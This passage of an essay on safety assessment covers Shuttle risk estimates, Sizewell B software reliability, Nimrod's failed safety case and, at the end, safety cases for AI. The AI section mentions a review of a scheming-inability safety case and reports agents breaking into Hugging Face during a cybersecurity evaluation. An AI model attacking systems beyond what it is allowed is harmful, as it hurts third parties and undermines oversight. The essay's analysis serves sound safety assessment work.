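NASA eventually went back to PRA and used it to reassess earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) adjusted the agency's latest model to match the design at each stage and calculated the risk at the time. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the calculated chance of losing the crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight and soon rose to 1 in 10.

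If the risk was really about 1 in 10, as the retrospective figure suggests, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were also far too optimistic. A crude estimate from the record of earlier rockets was closer, since 1 in 25 for each of two boosters comes to about 1 in 12. The match is partly luck, because the retrospective figure also covers causes of loss unrelated to the boosters. A risk of 1 in 10 is consistent with the loss of one Shuttle in the first 25 flights, since at that rate there would be one loss or none about 27% of the time.

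The risk barely improved over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and smaller fixes followed. The risk then rose by about 80% when NASA, following a federal directive, stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, and more foam began to break off and hit the spacecraft. Changes after the loss of Columbia reduced the risk by about 35%. Hamlin puts the total reduction at almost a factor of ten.

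The model that produced these figures included the lessons of both accidents, so the accidents can't independently check it. Benjamin and colleagues also removed those lessons from the model to see what a careful PRA might have found before the accidents. They concluded that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what such a study would have shown. A PRA in 1985 would therefore probably have shown that the managers' figure was too low, but it would still have missed most of the risk.

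NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about 1 in every 68 flights. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

### Columbia and the foam strikes

The second loss was Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had punctured the front edge of a wing. Hot gas entered the hole as the Shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

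Foam had hit Shuttles many times before. NASA's designers had not meant it to come off, but each Shuttle landed safely, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights, the same reasoning they had applied to the O-rings. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists nine earlier flights with significant heat-shield problems during re-entry, including one in 1985 on which heat burned through part of a wing flap. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) reports that astronauts and NASA's head of mission safety were worried about the heat-shield tiles as early as 1988, when the agency invited an outside researcher to study Shuttle risks.

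After the Columbia accident, NASA added in-orbit inspection, repair and crew rescue to its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, calls the PRA a "living" analysis.

### Recording reasons and objections

The managers' figure was hard to challenge because nobody had written down where it came from. Even after Challenger, NASA proposed to rank hazards with words such as "unlikely". The National Academies' committee objected that two engineers could describe identical risks with different words. In NASA's draft, "very unlikely" seemed to mean about 1 in a million in one column and up to 1 in 100 in another. The committee wanted a number for each hazard, with an uncertainty range and a written rationale. It also wanted the rationale to include facts that made the hazard look worse, whereas NASA's existing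 paperwork gave reasons for keeping a part in service.

Objections also need to be recorded. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the solid rocket motor branch at Marshall signed two memos about the joint, the second of which called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to the second memo, and Thiokol apparently never saw either. No one reported the first eroded ring to the senior review before the next flight. The officials who approved launches could not weigh defeaters that had never reached them. In 2004 NASA gave its safety staff their own authority, which Johnson credits with improving the appeal path for dissenting opinions.

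Feynman had trouble getting his dissent on the record. The commission's executive officer told him that everyone had seen his appendix, but the members Feynman asked had not. He had to threaten to take his name off the main report before the appendix appeared as he wanted.

Feynman did find one group at NASA that took anomalies seriously. A separate team tested the Shuttle's flight software as a hostile customer would. Whenever the team found an error, the programmers treated it as a grave matter and traced its cause, even though no flight had been in danger. The team had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

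## Sizewell B: how much testing can show about safety software

The testers of the Shuttle's flight software had found about six errors, but nobody could work out from that how many were left. Britain's nuclear industry had the same difficulty with Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast. It was the first British reactor to rely mainly on computers to shut it down when something went wrong, and the program had about 100,000 lines. Before the reactor could start, its owner, Nuclear Electric, had to justify a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the system, the chance that it would fail when needed.

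### Why software fails

A pump fails because a bearing wears out or a seal cracks, and replacing it with an identical new pump puts the plant back where it was. Software doesn't wear out, but fails when an input triggers a mistake that somebody made in specifying, designing or writing it. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports the findings of a study group set up by the government's nuclear safety advisers. The group concluded that assessors must assume that any program of reasonable size contains such mistakes.

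As a result, several habits of reliability engineering work less well for software. A bridge that survives a load of 10 tonnes will usually survive 9, so a proof load is good evidence of its strength. But a program that handles one set of sensor readings correctly may still fail on an almost identical set. Spare copies of the program don't help much either, because they contain the same faults and can fail together, which is called common-cause failure.

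Even repairs are risky. Engineers once made a software change to American telephone switches that they thought was too small to need testing, and it brought down the eastern seaboard's long-distance network for several hours. Littlewood and colleagues advise that often the only safe course is to treat a changed program as a new one.

Engineers can also be wrong about which inputs a program will receive. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it reused Ariane 4 software whose designers had not planned for the new rocket's launch conditions.

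This does not mean that computers are usually worse than the equipment they replace. By 1991, the computers in the shutdown systems of Canada's CANDU reactors had run for a total of 288 years. Every computer failure had been in the safe direction, whereas about one in four failures in the conventional parts was potentially unsafe. But the regulator has to decide years before this kind of record is available.

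### The argument over Sizewell's software

Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on computers, and the secondary one is hard-wired, with no software. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that each system has four channels and acts when two of the four agree.

A minister told Parliament that the computers would protect against all faults and the backup only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). This makes sense because more frequent faults need more reliable protection to keep accidents equally rare. Suppose one fault occurs every year and another once in 10,000 years. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 limits accidents from the rare fault to one in 10 million years. The yearly fault needs a pfd of 1 in 10 million to achieve the same accident rate.

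Nuclear Electric could not load fuel until the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had approved its safety case. The inspectors accepted that nobody could calculate the software's reliability from its design, so they asked for several separate lines of evidence, including compliance with international standards, traceable checks of the program against its requirements, commissioning tests, and an independent examination of the finished product. In 1991 they judged that a system meeting all these conditions could support a pfd of about 1 in 10,000, but they did not think anyone could in practice demonstrate 1 in 100,000.

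In the end, the safety case relied on a weaker figure of 1 in 1,000 for the computers, and on 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired backup. Nuclear engineers could accept the weaker figure because the plant had other safeguards, and its overall risk didn't change much with the reliability of one system.

Outsiders challenged the case while the reactor was still under construction. *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (The Independent, 1992) reported that members of the government's advisory committee feared undetected design faults in the software and gaps in the backup. The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. Six months later, the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a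 program of 100,000 lines and found gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification.

Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software. This answers the complaint about length well, because a pfd of 1 in 1,000 leaves room for faults. It is less convincing on the complaint about gaps, which is an undercutting defeater because incomplete checks would give less support to any figure, including 1 in 1,000. Hansard (1993) records the inspectorate's view that the letter raised no safety issue it wasn't already examining. Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system.

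The independent assessment was thorough. The assessors working for Nuclear Electric put in about as much effort as the developers had and used different techniques, so part of their work became a separate line of evidence. The assessors and the regulator agreed that the software was good enough for 1 in 1,000. Other specialists accepted the figure but wanted more confidence in it. They thought the engineers should have run the software through a large random sample of realistic simulated emergencies and counted the failures.

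### What a run of successful tests can support

Suppose that a program's true pfd is p and that each test is an independent demand. The program survives one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers choose n so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

then a program with a pfd of p or worse has at most a probability α of passing them all. When the program does pass, the testers can claim a pfd below p at confidence 1 − α. Solving for n gives

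n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p), or roughly −ln α / p when p is small.

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and n is about 4.6/p. The 3/n rule used earlier for reactors and the Shuttle is the same calculation at 95% confidence. A simulated demand on the Sizewell software took about five minutes on average, so a small p requires a lot of testing time.

| pfd to support at 99% confidence | Demands without failure | Time on one test rig |
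|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 440 years |

The confidence figure measures how demanding the test is, not the probability that this program is good enough. That probability also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, each of which may have defeaters. The simulator must produce each kind of emergency about as often as the real plant would. If the one kind that triggers a fault is ten times as common in the plant as in the tests, the true pfd can be ten times the tested one. The demands must also be independent, so running 4,600 trivial variations of the same emergency isn't enough.

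The checking method must also catch every failure. If it misses half of them, 4,600 apparently clean tests support only a failure rate of 2 in 1,000. The software has to stay the same too. When programmers fix a fault that a test exposed, they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding whether Sizewell B needed such tests. But the specialists who wanted them had a good case. The tests would have taken sixteen days of machine time, which is very little compared with an assessment as large as the development project. Most of the expense would have been in building a realistic simulator and checking every result. In return, the tests would have given direct evidence of the whole system's reliability, whereas evidence of careful programming is only indirect. When ONR, the present nuclear regulator, assessed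 a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the independent checks planned for its protection system included statistical testing.

### Why the two figures could not simply be multiplied

The whole protection system at Sizewell B needed a pfd of 1 in 10 million, the last row of the table. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that the safety case reached this figure by combining 1 in 1,000 for the computers with 1 in 10,000 for the backup. Multiplying those numbers gives the pfd of the whole system only if the computers and the backup fail independently, and nobody could assume that they did.

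Even separate teams using different technology tend to have trouble with the same problems. Suppose that 1% of emergencies are hard and the rest are easy. Each of two systems handles every easy case but fails on a tenth of the hard ones. Each then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two would give a 1 in a million chance that both fail. But when the first system fails, the emergency must be a hard one, so the second has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

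Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed that their failures aren't independent. Littlewood and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding a second, different program makes a system only about ten times more reliable.

At Sizewell, the engineers argued that 1 in 10,000 was a very cautious figure for such a simple backup, and that this caution made up for any dependence. Littlewood objects that this trades off two different things. The argument works only if someone knows how much dependence there is, and nobody could measure that.

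His alternative makes better use of the backup's simplicity. A simple enough device might have no design faults at all, in which case it never fails for that reason and neither does the combined system. If the device does have a fault, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the computers do. Ignoring worn-out hardware, this gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(computers fail) × P(backup has a design fault)

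provided that the existence of a fault in the backup doesn't make the computers more likely to fail. That is easier to believe than independence between two sets of failures, because the second factor concerns whether the designers of one simple device made a mistake, and has nothing to do with which emergencies are hard. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 for the computers and 99.99% confidence in a faultless backup would again give 1 in 10 million.

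*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) proved that this multiplication gives a safe upper bound if the two probabilities are known. In practice assessors can only estimate them, and the estimates can depend on each other. For example, if both systems relied on the same mistaken study of how the reactor behaves, an assessor who discovered the mistake would have to lower their confidence in both systems. 99.99% is also a very high level of confidence to have in a proof. Littlewood admits that nobody can measure the probability of perfection directly, so an expert has to judge it.

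The argument is still a good reason to keep a backup simple. It also shows why the gaps in Sizewell's backup mattered, since in any emergency the backup didn't cover, the plant depended on the computers alone, with their 1 in 1,000 chance of failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

An aircraft's flight-control computer works continuously, so engineers state its reliability as failures per hour. To show with 99% confidence that it meets the aviation figure of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, they would have to run one computer for 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) without a failure.

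Two papers published in 1993 examined whether there was any way round this. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. Testing one copy of a system that just met this requirement would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

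The two NASA researchers then examined reliability growth models, which use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable a program has become. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 faults. But the later faults would so rarely cause failures that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend fitted to a handful of repairs holds far beyond the data, and even if it does, testing would take too long to support the claim.

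Speeding up the tests helps only some systems. If a system received one input a day in service and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second, so there is almost no idle time to skip. Tests of reactor protection are easier to speed up because real emergencies are rare, but at five minutes per test, testing is still slow.

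Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the observer's side. Someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, in the sense of giving equal weight to every possible rate, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. Under that starting assumption, the chance that it survives another s hours is

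t / (t + s)

After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is one half, so a billion hours of perfect operation would justify only 50% confidence that the next billion will be free of failures. A stronger claim requires other evidence, such as the quality of the developers' methods or the success of their earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence was far too weak to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

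The 1993 argument was about what engineers can show before software enters service, and both papers allow that a program may be more reliable than they can show. So the papers are compatible with the record of airliner software, some of which has run for years in hundreds of aircraft without a known failure. That record also fits Rushby's explanation that certifiers rely on confidence that the software has no faults at all, then check it as the fleet grows.

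### When doubt is larger than the claim

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by claiming less than they believe. An assessor who is 99% sure that a pfd is below 1 in 10,000 might claim only 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argued that assessors should quantify their confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied when it is mathematically justified to replace a strong claim held with some doubt with a weaker claim held without doubt.

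Their approach grew into conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible value of the pfd, and few experts can honestly supply one. In the conservative version, the expert states only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst chooses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

Let x be the expert's doubt that the pfd is below p. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly p if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

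(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

For the assessor in the example, x is 0.01 and p is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. This is about ten times higher than the cautious-looking claim of 1 in 1,000. Making p smaller hardly helps, because even a claimed pfd of zero would leave a bound of 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with this bound, the assessor would need to be about 99.91% sure that the pfd was below 1 in 10,000.

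The worst case is unrealistic, because nobody who doubts a protection system thinks the alternative is one that fails every time. A single successful test rules out a system that always fails, and a longer run of successes rules out most of the merely bad ones. Combining the tests with the expert's judgment supports a much stronger claim than either does alone. If the software in the example handles 1,000 realistic demands without failing, the worst remaining case gives a bound of about 1 in 9,600. Those tests alone would support only about 1 in 220 at 99% confidence.

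This result depends on the tests being relevant to the doubt. If the assessor's 1% doubt is mostly about whether the specification is right, and the testers judged success by that same specification, 1,000 passes would not reduce it. A list of doubts is therefore more useful than a single percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement, and that the safety case should include any remaining doubts, with a judgment of how likely and how serious they are.

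### Driverless cars

The 1998 study group advised against using neural networks in systems that must be highly reliable, because the networks' behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. Driverless cars now depend on neural networks. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, points out that AI systems generally lack a specification of how they should behave, which limits what testing can achieve. Testers can't detect every failure if they can't say exactly what correct behaviour is. The same difficulty arises with rare harmful outputs of language models.

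In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much test driving would be enough to assess the safety of driverless cars. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, counted deaths, which are easy to recognise, and compared them with the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly a hundred deaths.

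A safe car could easily fail the first of these tests. If driverless cars had a fifth of the death rate of human-driven cars, a fleet would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale or into service.

Companies put driverless cars into service anyway, which has since produced evidence that RAND did not have. In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared its cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. They had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury.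 They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

This is strong evidence about injuries, because injury crashes are common enough to count. The figures for human drivers are less certain than the mileage, since police records miss some minor crashes and the researchers had to estimate how many. The researchers also worked for the company whose cars they were judging, although they took the crash data from reports that federal regulators require. Neither the estimate nor the conflict of interest comes close to explaining a gap of 96%.

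The study can't settle RAND's question about deaths. At the human rate, we would expect about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would rule out only rates above about 5 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human figure. Waymo's cars have driven much farther since. Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this assumes that the cars' rare fatal mistakes become less common along with their ordinary ones. A car could handle junctions very well and still have a fault that appears only in an unusual situation at high speed.

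The result also does not automatically apply to another company's cars, or to motorways and snow if the fleet has rarely driven in those conditions. The assumption that the software stays the same fails too, because companies keep updating it. Most updates presumably make the cars safer, and a steady fall in crashes from one version to the next would support that. But an update can put the same new fault into every car in the fleet, so the miles driven before the update are only indirect evidence about the software now on the road.

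## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that misjudged the fatal hazard

A long record can also mislead an aircraft's owners if engineers have modified the aircraft along the way. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had flown for about thirty years before the Ministry of Defence required a safety case for it. The people who wrote the case, which they finished in 2005, assumed that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

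### How fuel reached the hot duct

The crew learned of the fire just after refuelling in flight, and the aircraft broke apart six minutes later, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The fire was in a dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic extinguisher, and a duct carrying hot air from the engines ran through it.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped back in through the joints. He considered a leaking pipe coupling inside the bay the next most likely source. An earlier RAF board of inquiry had considered the two equally likely.

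The danger had built up in stages, according to the review's executive summary (reprinted by Parallel Project Training). The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 its successor added an air-conditioning unit, which kept the duct hot for much of a flight. In about 1989 it added permanent refuelling equipment, which provided a new source of fuel.

Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator after the accident. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 failed. In that case, the valve and the duct worked as designed, but the design let fuel from the valve reach the duct. An estimate based only on the failure rates of parts would have missed this hazard. In *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, Jones and Wilson (2016) call an unsafe interaction between systems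 that results from their location a zonal hazard, and class it as a form of common-cause failure.

### The evidence behind the classification

BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

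BAE's engineers listed the risk of fire from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. The project team later rated it "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

The Authority's manual sets out how poor the supporting evidence was:

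| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| The affected zone had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak every fortnight |

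The estimated leak rate was far lower than experience suggested. At one leak per million flying hours, a leak every fortnight would require about 26 million flying hours a year, or roughly 3,000 aircraft in the air at all times. The gap would be smaller if the figure applied to each coupling separately, since an aircraft has many, but the Authority still judges it "far too optimistic". The RAF already had a rebutting defeater in the records of leaks, which showed 30 coupling leaks a year as early as 1988.

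The safety case also missed the route the fuel probably took, although crews had already seen fuel escape from the relief valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

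### How three organisations signed it off

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73 was in both groups, so these shares overlap. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from the customer and gave the impression that the task was complete.

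The customer could have found out by reading the reports, but its project team didn't read them carefully or check the work. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and had failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no searching questions, and later approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

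The case had passed through three organisations, one of them independent on paper. But the second and third had both signed on the assumption that BAE had done its job, so an outsider counting signatures would have had more confidence in the case than it deserved.

### The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people working on the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, so an open hazard looked to them like unfinished paperwork.

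Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe, but weaker evidence than they thought. For much of that time the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the ageing fleet harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing its retirement. The RAF had also already lost Nimrods in other accidents, including one that its crew ditched after a fire they couldn't put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". NASA's managers had similarly relied on past flights when they judged the danger of foam strikes.

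Financial pressure and reorganisation made careful scrutiny less likely. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, describes how inspectors warned in 1998 of too few staff, declining experience and growing demands on an old aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% over five years. Baber said he sometimes felt "abandoned" after he lost a layer of senior supervision. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained people's failures, but he did not excuse them.

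AIN (2008) reported that after the accident, the RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling of the Nimrods and stopped using some of their hot-air systems. The RAF could have taken both precautions earlier, which supports Haddon-Cave's view that a proper assessment would have saved XV230. However, the fleet was busy, and commanders might have resisted the restrictions without an accident to justify them.

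### Shorter cases written by the owner

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but thought the military version had become "positively dangerous", because people took reassurance from thick consultants' documents they never read. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house instead of paying industry, with a major role for frontline crews and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case throughout its life, backed by a single risk register.

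A good argument for short safety cases is that no evaluator has the resources to find every flaw in a very complex one, as *DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing systems so that they are easier to certify, points out. According to the paper, the Nimrod documents drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and a source of ignition must not meet outside the engines. A reviewer with only that requirement and a drawing of the dry bay might have done better than one with the whole file. But a short case can leave out details that a critic needs. Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen's advice, from an earlier rail inquiry, to keep the details elsewhere and show readers where to find them.

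Writing the safety case in-house is less clearly a solution, because the ministry's own project team rated H73 "Tolerable". Owners know their equipment better than consultants do, but they also have to meet budgets and keep aircraft flying. Haddon-Cave therefore also called for an independent airworthiness authority, and the government told Parliament in December 2009 that it would create one (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

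The reforms have only partly succeeded. The new Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case", and according to its manual, many cases were still just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her objections alongside Haddon-Cave's, starting with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to collect reasons why it is. Leveson also worries that regulators adopt the presenters' way of thinking instead of acting as their adversaries, according to Andrew Rae's summary in a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety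 Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson's alternative is hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. An engineer asked to show that the dry bay is safe may be satisfied by a sentence about fire suppression, but would have a reason to inspect the aircraft if asked to find a way for fuel to reach the duct.

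The Nimrod case supports her diagnosis better than her remedy. The "safe anyway" assumption is a clear example of confirmation bias. But BAE's engineers did carry out a hazard analysis, and they listed the fire. The analysis failed because they left it unfinished and others then closed the hazard on bad evidence. The two approaches can also work together. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes building the safety argument on the results of earlier analyses meant to show that hazards exist.

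Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, civil aviation's approval engineers don't suffer badly from it. This is a fair point against blaming safety cases in particular, since anyone who approves a design can be biased towards it. But it doesn't show that the bias is harmless. On the Boeing 737 Max, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

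Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is real. Habli and colleagues call it a credible concern, though they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. The defenders' best reply is that an explicit argument gives critics something to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the case as "an instrument for wider challenge".

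The Nimrod safety case stated that the duct was hot only during engine start. A single Nimrod engineer could have quickly refuted that claim, whereas a bare certificate of airworthiness would have contained nothing to refute. But no such engineer saw the claim in time, so stating claims explicitly helps only if somebody with the right knowledge reads the case and wants to find fault with it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Rushby and Bloomfield's method, acknowledges that outside reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. It therefore asks engineers to search for defeaters throughout the work and record them. It also suggests writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. Engineers could easily have written one for the Nimrod from the leak records, the hot duct and the missing extinguisher.

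### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

One disaster can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm. Investigators study the cases that failed, but successes can go unnoticed. On the oil platform Wilkinson described, the safety case led the operator to fit missing shutdown valves, which may have prevented an accident.

The evidence on accident rates is thin and mostly indirect. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* covers the wider arrangements by which an organisation manages risk. Several of the studies it reviewed found significantly fewer accidents in organisations with a certified system. Another 18 relied on what staff said about safety. The reviewers concluded that such systems appear to reduce accidents, but they found few good studies and no agreement about which components helped most. A safety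 case is often one product of such a system, so the finding is mildly encouraging for safety cases, but the benefit could easily come from something else, such as committed managers.

Better evidence on whether safety cases work would be hard to get. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that industries develop safety cases so differently that it is difficult to tell which features affect safety. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with other reforms, so a later fall in accidents might have several causes. Habli and colleagues note that one could ask whether any safety activity works. That is a reason not to single out safety cases for abolition, but it is no reason to be confident that they work.

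### Challenge, independence and open items

The case for adversarial review therefore rests more on what went wrong in particular cases than on accident statistics. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned that people who know how to write a safety case often lack the skill to criticise one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what such criticism can involve for an AI system. Two reviewers each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument, checked the logic of every element, and then criticised each other's work. They marked the defeaters they found directly on the argument.

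Reviewers, including outside evaluators of AI models, also need to be independent in practice. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but it had never clarified what that role required. A useful contract would have required it to read the reports, compare them with an actual aircraft and send written objections to someone above the project team.

A safety case should show its open items to the person who signs it. Some newer notations record each unresolved doubt in the argument, but a simpler measure would have been enough for the Nimrod. Stating the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page, and naming the most serious ones, would have made BAE's omission much harder to hide. The project team might still have signed, but it would have known that nobody had finished assessing the risk of a fire around the hot duct.

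## A safety case for AI-assisted cyberattacks: listing doubts and putting numbers on confidence

The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case could not easily see how much of it was unfinished. Researchers who write safety cases for AI have tried to avoid this by recording each doubt in the argument, next to the claim it challenges. Some have also tried to calculate how much confidence is left. They have worked through one example in particular detail, the claim that an AI model cannot give attackers meaningful help with hacking.

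Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as a template that a developer would complete with its own test results. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They chose an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This was the simplest kind of argument, and developers at the time mostly relied on it, often without spelling it out. The alternatives are a control argument, which holds that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model could cause harm but reliably won't.

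The inability premise no longer holds for the strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident and concludes that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems. For hacking, these arguments already fail for any model that can break into a real company, so its developer would have to argue from safeguards instead. A developer could still use the template for a weaker model.

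### From the top claim to a test score

In words, the main branches of the template look like this:

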